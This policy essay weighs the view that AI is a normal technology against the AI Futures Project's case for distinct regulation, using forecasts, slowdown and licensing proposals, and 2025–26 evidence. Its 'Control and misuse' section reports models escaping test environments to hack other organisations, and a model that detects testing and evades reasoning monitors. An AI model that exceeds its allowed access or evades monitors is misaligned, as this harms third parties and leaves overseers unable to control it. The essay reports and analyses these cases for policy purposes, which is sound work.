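The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, makes the fullest case that AI will change too quickly for ordinary regulation. Its 2025 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six theses that it attributes to their essay: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces strict speed limits, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, that control is enough without alignment, that officials can set aside "speculative" risks, and that there is no need to prepare for distant risks.

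Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow diffusion came largely from places like hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious adopters, and that the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire technicians and train its staff, but a doctor who wants ChatGPT to look over a treatment plan needs only a browser. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The AI Futures Project thinks AI spreads this quickly because it is general and somewhat like a human assistant, so people can fit it into their work without asking anyone, and sometimes against company policy. The group also doesn't trust companies to test AI carefully before releasing it. Shortly before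 it wrote its reply, the social network X had released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler".

These figures show how many people use AI but are weak evidence of how much they depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text and images, in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure, since an official could take a bad tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. Both points can be right. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes is still responsible for the treatment, and the hospital has not reorganised anything, so the boldest users may determine how fast casual use spreads without determining how fast the economy changes. But casual use is enough to expose people to a faulty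 or manipulative system, and it makes it less certain that organisations will try AI on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones.

The AI Futures Project argues that the adopters that matter are AI companies, governments and armies, so most of its case does not depend on doctors and lawyers. AI companies can use AI to speed up their own research because they face little regulation and their staff already know how to use it. Politicians and their aides may let AI influence the rules that govern it, and in one survey 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, which the AI Futures Project considers a serious gap, because a government that depends on civilian AI for its army has a reason not to restrain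 the companies that make it.

On the speed limits, the writers note that self-driving cars took two decades to develop, while a teenager learns to drive in a few months. They conclude that development was slow because the cars needed so much data, and that future systems may need far less. A reader objected in the comments that people may learn such skills quickly because evolution has already given them much of what they need. Some experiments would also stay slow however well a machine learned from them. A drug trial, for example, lasts as long as the patients take to respond. The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will take over AI research gradually, but is not reassured, because exponential growth is gradual at every point and can still become extremely fast.

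The project's writers also see no reason to think the best human forecasters or persuaders mark the limit of what is possible. Forecasting improved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of unusually accurate forecasters, and again when websites began combining many people's predictions. An observer in 1980 would therefore have set the limit too low. The writers concede that forecasting was a well-chosen example and may be near its ceiling. The same reader noted that records in fields like athletics tend to improve by ever smaller amounts. The history of forecasting suggests that machines could beat today's best humans, but it doesn't show by how much.

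They accept that audits and monitoring can help control systems close to human level, and think these could buy valuable time. They doubt that such methods would hold against something far more capable, just as a good password keeps out ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Intelligence services also check their agents' loyalty, because no security procedure makes a disloyal agent safe. The writers think AI has to be aligned for the same reason.

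On speculative risks, the AI Futures Project argues that the chance of nuclear war is also very hard to estimate, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not count it as speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The project's writers add that in early March 2020, predicting a Covid pandemic also relied on unproven assumptions. Covid is a convenient example to choose in hindsight, though they do mention the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. They are partly arguing against a position they inferred, since Narayanan and Kapoor never tell officials to ignore catastrophic misalignment. The two sides are closest on distant risks. The AI Futures Project wants cheap preparation even for a crisis 50 years away, much as earlier care with antibiotics would have helped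 against resistant bacteria, and several of its proposals match Narayanan and Kapoor's. Its writers call the pair "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

### When do they expect it?

The main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected it to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. Its forecasts have since moved both earlier and later. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had.

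The forecasters then moved their dates earlier again. They track the arrival of an "automated coder", AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected.

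In August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and set out a simple way to make one. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He thinks the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder will arrive when programmers work at 20 times their normal speed. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028. The forecasters also compared events with their old scenario and found the world moving at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, is more cautious and gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

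An automated coder would still be less capable than a superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that his median estimate for when AI research would be fully automated was the end of 2028. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, recorded before the 2026 revisions, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with about a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more.

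The inputs to these forecasts are rough. In surveys, Anthropic employees reported that AI's boost to their coding speed had grown from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. A METR study found a boost of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low. Kokotajlo and his colleagues suspect that the employees exaggerate, but argue that the trend is still informative if the exaggeration stays constant. Their forecasts now also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in, so they are best read as estimates of how little time there might be if nobody acts.

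### Slowing down

One response to the speed of AI development is to slow it down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to do so and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls this Plan A and recommends it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project wants several companies in several countries to scale up slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the whole plan depends on joint regulation with China, because American analysts in the scenario insist that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone.

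Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and verify what the others were doing. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders could check for dangerous practices and competitors could catch up. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy any data centres built since it was made, so that a renewed race would not start with far more computing power than the old one. Even with this slowdown, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the scenario, the economy would roughly double each year, and by 2036 or 2037 fewer than one in ten Americans would still have a job.

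Kapoor and Narayanan have argued that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, so governments could not enforce such a deal. Plan A treats computing power as the equivalent. It estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and that a secret project running on smuggled chips would fall behind. It also estimates that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter objected that researchers might discover a method so efficient that a superhuman system could run on modest hardware, making limits on data centres useless. Defenders replied that Plan A would also slow research on methods. They had reservations about the commenter's remedy, a ban on sharing dangerous findings, because secrecy would also make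 it harder for the public to judge the risks.

The authors themselves put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at only 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be better to start with American regulation and expand it into an international agreement later. It argues that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. One proposal would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research.

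Sceptics have a strong objection to the whole argument: AI research may not accelerate in this way. The need for experiments, computing power and judgement about which problems matter could hold it back, and Owen and Bye's agents, working alone, fell far short of human researchers. If self-improvement stays weak, most of the case for an international slowdown fails. The project has still identified a gap in ordinary regulation, because product rules generally do not cover a model that a company uses only in its own research. Even someone who thinks the forecast dates are far too early could want a government to know how much of that research AI is doing.

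### Emergent capability

Derek Thompson starts much closer to the normal technology view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI. He agrees that new technologies normally produce bubbles and monopolies, destroy some jobs while creating others, and go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up.

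Thompson then asks what happens if the view is wrong. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, who put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%. But Thompson's worry about unforeseen abilities does not depend on that date, because it applies to any model whose maker learns what it can do only after building it. Kapoor and Narayanan responded to this worry later that month.

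An AI developer trains a model on a great deal of data and then tests it to find out what it has learned, whereas a car company decides what a vehicle is for before designing it. Training that makes a model better at repairing software can also make it better at finding weaknesses to attack, whether or not anyone intended that. Users may discover further abilities when they connect the model to new tools. Someone can therefore expect AI to change offices slowly and still worry about what the next model will be able to do.

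Rules that depend on a product's stated purpose are poorly suited to general-purpose AI. The campaign group ControlAI, which proposes licences for AI models, warns that a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval only for one narrow use. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate large AI developers as organisations, rather than particular models or uses. It leaves aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and notes that many harmful uses, including identity fraud, are already illegal. Regulating the developer has an advantage when nobody knows what the next model will do, because the developer already has a duty to look for dangers before anyone has found one.

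However, surprise alone does not make AI exceptional. Drug companies cannot foresee every side effect, and governments respond by requiring trials before sale and reports afterwards. By this comparison, Thompson's argument supports applying a familiar kind of regulation to a new product. Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to restricting models also apply here, since a rival may soon release a similar one.

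The comparison with drugs helps but is incomplete. Users can extend a model in ways its testers never tried, while a drug's chemistry stays the same in every patient. Nor can anyone recall an open-weight model the way a drug company can withdraw a faulty product. Thompson's argument therefore gives good support for testing the model itself, before release and throughout its use, and some support for letting officials delay a release when the tests find something alarming. It gives little support for a general halt, since a government that can find a dangerous ability in time can deal with that model and leave the others alone.

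### Who wants a halt, a licence or more oversight?

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI want a halt. Plan A, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, takes a similar position but would let progress continue under supervision. In its scenario, a pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI has matched the best human experts, and could last indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Plan A also describes a stricter Plan S, which one co-author called a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The two groups differ mainly over whether people can safely use expert-level AI to help solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it alone in a decade, but thinks a huge number of fast AI researchers might do so in a few years if they were already trustworthy.

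Supporters of licensing would let development continue but require developers to get permission for each new model. ControlAI, which also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, proposes automatic approval for a new model that closely resembles a licensed one and is not significantly more capable. Changes that made an approved model more capable would have to meet the safety rules again, and companies would still need any approvals specific to their sector. Thompson is less committed to a general licensing system, but he is willing to stop companies from selling some products, which puts him closer to licensing than to a halt. The United States has already moved some way towards licensing without a licensing law. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the Trump administration's June 2026 restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI as a licensing scheme in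 practice.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger oversight, complains in its August 2026 blueprint that the administration blocks releases on criteria it has not specified. ARI would instead set minimum federal standards for every large developer's published safety framework, which explains how the company manages serious risks. This goes further than a transparency rule, which a company could satisfy by publishing a weak framework and following it. The Carnegie Endowment authors also want rules for how large developers manage risk.

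Many people inside the industry also want oversight, and some want governments to prepare for stronger measures. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP (2026), a set of policy recommendations from the think tank Institute for Progress, takes up that request and suggests that the United States use its existing talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. People with very different forecasts can support such preparation partly because it does not commit anyone to slowing down.

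OpenAI has also accepted part of the argument from speed. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, the company reports early signs of recursive self-improvement and expects it to create problems that existing institutions cannot handle. It wants capable public evaluators and is open to further precautions if the risks change. OpenAI has some interest in making AI sound powerful, but it is not obvious how it would gain from telling legislators that their institutions are inadequate.

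All of these proposals try to govern the development of AI, where some critics think regulation works least well. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin regards rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis as feasible and already under way. He treats frontier research as a separate problem, with structural obstacles that would remain even if those rules succeeded. The obstacles are greatest for a halt, which needs rival states to cooperate. They matter less for oversight, because a government can inspect companies in its own territory without other states' agreement.

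## What does the evidence of 2025 and 2026 say about the two views?

Both camps expected AI to keep improving, so record test scores do little to settle their disagreement. Evidence is more useful where their predictions differ. Kapoor and colleagues, who hold the normal technology view, see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose answers a computer can check, on which AI has improved rapidly. Those who want a distinct response because of AI's speed expect it to become good at open-ended work too, especially AI research.

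| Kind of evidence | Normal technology view expects | Distinct-response view expects |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Fast gains, mostly where answers are easy to check | Fast gains that reach open-ended work |
| Diffusion | Deep changes to work over decades | Fast adoption where it matters most, such as AI companies, governments and armies |
| AI research by AI | Gradual help, with people still setting the pace | A speed-up that feeds on itself |
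| Control and misuse | Failures that people can contain and learn from | Failures that grow with capability until some outrun repair |

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five signs that AI no longer follows the pattern of earlier technologies: simple trends stop predicting how well new models perform; AI systems improve their own training without human oversight; harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it; shortages of computing power, energy and data stop limiting AI; and AI overwhelms labour markets, schools and the law within months. These signs need not appear together. The first is easy to misread, because progress can follow a predictable trend and still be very fast.

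The argument from irreversibility predicts little that anyone could observe in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares think weaker systems may be manageable right up until a stronger one is not, so neither a few calm years nor a few minor accidents would settle whether they are right. The events of 2025 and 2026 bear mainly on the arguments from speed and from unforeseen abilities.

### Capability

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts the player in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so general knowledge helps less than in an exam. At launch, people could solve all of the games and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

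Astra got that score with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The setup is the software around a model, and it can affect things like what the model remembers from one step to the next. On the standard setup Astra scored 30 points lower, at 70.3%, which is less than the 79% that Mowshowitz reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Even the lower scores are a large improvement in eight months. Customers and attackers can also build better software around a model, so an official who tests it only in a standard setup may underestimate what it can do.

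Mathematics advanced even more visibly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project noted in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

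A major result in mathematics may change little outside it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how long certain computing problems must take, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. For one problem, the exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992, an improvement theorists had believed impossible. On a list of a million numbers, that would save about 1% of the steps, and the extra work the new method requires could easily cancel the saving. Companies are therefore unlikely to reorganise because of the result.

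The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that AI systems now match or surpass human experts in a growing number of domains, and that this trend could plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years.

All this counts heavily against anyone who expected progress to stall, but neither view depended on a stall. Mathematics is the clearest example of work that a computer can check, so the proofs fit the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe. But supporters of the normal technology view had argued that few real tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform human experts, and research mathematics is starting to look like one of those tasks.

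### Diffusion

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures include any use of AI, so a bakery that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI.

In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup reported that 53% of the employees it surveyed used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. The share of employees using AI can exceed the share of firms using it because large firms employ so many people, and because some staff use AI without their employer's knowledge. Gallup's figures don't measure how much of the working day employees spend using AI, or whether anyone's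 job has changed.

McKinsey came closest to measuring results. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. The figure includes effects of any size, and managers may struggle to tell what caused a change in profit. It can also miss benefits, because competing firms may pass their savings on to customers.

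The three surveys fit the normal technology view well. Many people have tried AI, but far fewer rely on it every day, and the effect on profits has not spread even though the models have improved enormously. However, the surveys do not show what is holding firms back. If the cause is slow reorganisation, better models will not help much, but if firms are waiting for AI that makes fewer mistakes, adoption could speed up soon after such a model arrives. A few years of data also cannot confirm a forecast about decades.

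AI use looks very different inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, up 62% from September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked about staff, the median answer was 40%. This evidence supports the AI Futures Project's earlier argument that the boldest adopters matter more than the average one.

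Investors are also betting on those adopters. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's trillion-dollar spending as a bet on recursive self-improvement and admitted that today's revenue cannot justify it, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. Slow adoption elsewhere might eventually cut off funding for better models, but had not by late 2026. Google's parent company alone expected to spend about $205 billion that year on AI infrastructure and related projects.

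### AI research by AI

The most detailed public test of AI as an independent researcher comes from CRUX, a project whose core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a certain kind of model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for.

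Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the open web. It could also delegate work to subagents and send its drafts to AI reviewing tools. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues preferred these researchers to ordinary reviewers partly because peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

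The human authors gave one AI paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1, a "strong reject". But they praised the literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The agents also did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing cloud machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

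The agents did badly at deciding what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

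Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found more realistic data but again failed to make a novel contribution. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for larger tests or writing the paper. The repeat makes it less likely that the first software caused the original failure.

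Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them harder to impress. The agents had to submit something even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

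A more basic objection is that AI companies may not need agents that can do this kind of work. Much of their progress may come from improving results on tasks that a computer can score, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that agents have already beaten experts at some of these. The weakness may not last either. Kirgis and colleagues connect it to an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which leading models failed to improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes. The ARC-AGI-3 results came a few months later. ARC-AGI-3 is a different test, but it also requires a player to work out an unfamiliar game, so we can't assume that agents will still make the same mistakes in a year.

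The companies' own data show rapid gains on smaller research tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says people are still central to the process.

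METR, an outside organization, tried to measure AI's effect on Anthropic's overall progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR looked at an index combining many benchmarks and found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, did not explain the change, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its range for capabilities in general was wider, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

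Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, while the company's models improved about twice as fast. The employees may be exaggerating, but the difference suggests that something other than their own speed limits the research, such as the time experiments take. This resembles the bottlenecks that the normal technology view describes, even though they should be weakest at a company like Anthropic. But a doubling is a large change, and METR saw no evidence of anything that would prevent further acceleration.

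Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. This worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave governments relying on a conclusion whose basis they may never see.

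In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) added that Google's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November, however, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

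Both statements may be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about four models and a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. He did not explain how Google uses self-improvement, and he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier, as reported in Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. If each new advance is harder to find than the last, AI could also be a major factor in keeping progress at its old pace without accelerating it.

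People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "pretty far from the end state", in which AI improves itself without people, but that loops of self-improvement already ran alongside its researchers. Cofounder Sergey Brin said Google was starting to get onto the "treadmill". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* sets these remarks beside a report by Gladstone AI, in which most of the researchers interviewed expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to 12 months. That forecast is hard to use unless the researchers meant the same thing by the phrase.

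This evidence suggests that AI now substantially speeds up AI research in at least one leading company, though people still make the most important decisions. That is more than the normal technology view led most readers to expect by 2026. But the runaway version of the distinct-response view requires each gain in speed to produce the next, and one doubling at one company cannot establish that. Computing power also remains scarce. Pichai said everyone in the industry wished they had twice as much as they had planned for.

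### Control and misuse

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards lowered for the test. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and Fortune (2026) described it as the first significant autonomous AI hack.

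Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI revealed its models' part in it five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reported. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to establish what the models had done, and with the research groups METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

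Anthropic reported four similar cases, in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described another episode, which caused no known harm. Three developers have now disclosed incidents, so the Hugging Face incident is hard to dismiss as one company's bad luck.

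These incidents are a problem for the normal technology view, which relies on ordinary security measures to keep capable systems in check. Some of the world's best-funded developers failed to contain their own models during safety tests. One of the models was not for sale, so rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would have come too late.

They are weaker evidence that AI will turn against people. OpenAI had set its models a hacking task, so the incident is clearer evidence of poor containment than of hostile aims. It also led to changes. The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and the company says this growth sped up significantly after it responded to the incident. On the normal technology view, this is how people learn from accidents. It is unclear whether the next failure will be as easy to survive, or whether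 the lessons from this one will apply to it.

Tests are becoming less reliable. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google reported it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the point where it could evade human oversight. He adds that the model recognises when it is being tested far more often than its predecessors did. It can also often get past monitors that read its written reasoning, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This drop in performance gives developers some protection for now, but it might shrink as models improve.

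Misuse puts pressure on defenders outside the laboratory. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before sites were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

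SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Defenders had found the flaws first, repaired the software and accepted a short disruption, much as supporters of resilience would hope. But they had very little time, and five days without a reported mass attack is a short record, since quieter break-ins can take much longer to discover. The result might have been far worse if a criminal group had run the same kind of audit first and told nobody.

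### What the evidence leaves open

In 2026 AI solved open problems in mathematics, while most American employees did not use it every day. Capabilities can advance quickly while adoption stays slow because the two depend on different things. A proof needs a model and a way to check the result, while a rise in profits needs customers, trained staff and often a reorganised firm. Slow adoption gives governments some reason to think they can handle changes in ordinary workplaces through the usual means, such as training and unemployment insurance, provided they keep checking the figures. It is of little help in settling several other disputes.

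One dispute is whether officials should be able to delay the release of a powerful model. The PHP episode shows how valuable a head start can be for defenders, which favours giving them access before the public. How long the head start lasts depends on how quickly rivals catch up, which adoption surveys do not measure.

The case for oversight inside AI companies is stronger than it was in early 2025, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing and Anthropic has not released the models that speed up its research. People still disagree about how much the companies should have to reveal, and to whom. OpenAI wants a legal duty on AI companies to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic let METR examine sensitive data but kept most of the key evidence from the public. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could see more than a public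 report contains, but voters would have to trust the inspector.

The hardest dispute is over whether to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. The chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also backed work on tools for pacing automated AI research, in a statement that Clark reproduces. Building such tools is easier to justify on present evidence than using them, because METR's findings make a dangerous acceleration plausible but don't show that one has begun. If the tools would take years to build, that is a good reason to start now, though people who expect governments to misuse them, or never to give them up, could accept the same findings and still oppose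 building them.

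## How has the United States government treated advanced AI?

President Donald Trump's administration spent 2025 removing rules on AI so that American companies could move faster. By December 2026 it was reportedly reviewing unreleased models in secret and had asked companies to pause one line of research. It never announced a change of view, and its officials often disagreed with each other. In most of their decisions, officials treated AI as a normal technology with unusually high economic stakes, but a few decisions make sense only if they thought some models were too dangerous to release freely.

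### Removing rules in 2025

Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, Trump repealed many of the AI safeguards President Joe Biden had introduced. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025). In the foreword, Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan covered innovation, infrastructure such as data centres, and international diplomacy and security. It also included instructions for agencies to find and remove regulations that held the industry back.

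People could want to win an AI race whether they see AI as a normal technology or expect superintelligence. If AI resembles electricity, the country that adopts it first may grow faster, and if AI leads to superintelligence, coming second could be far worse than losing some growth. But winning is little help if the winner cannot control what it has built. The plan called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it treated these risks as problems to manage while moving quickly, not as reasons to slow down.

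In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He also told the commerce secretary to list state laws that conflicted with federal policy and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. The administration argued that companies faced inconsistent and costly rules. This is a fair complaint, especially for a small company that would have to follow dozens of different laws.

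However, Congress had passed no general AI law to replace the state laws. The administration sent it a legislative framework in March 2026. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) summarises the framework as a call to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Those are the concerns of a government that sees AI as a normal technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor want a variety of regulators, so the December order opposed regulation more than their view requires.

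### The response to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Across about 50 partners, Mythos found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

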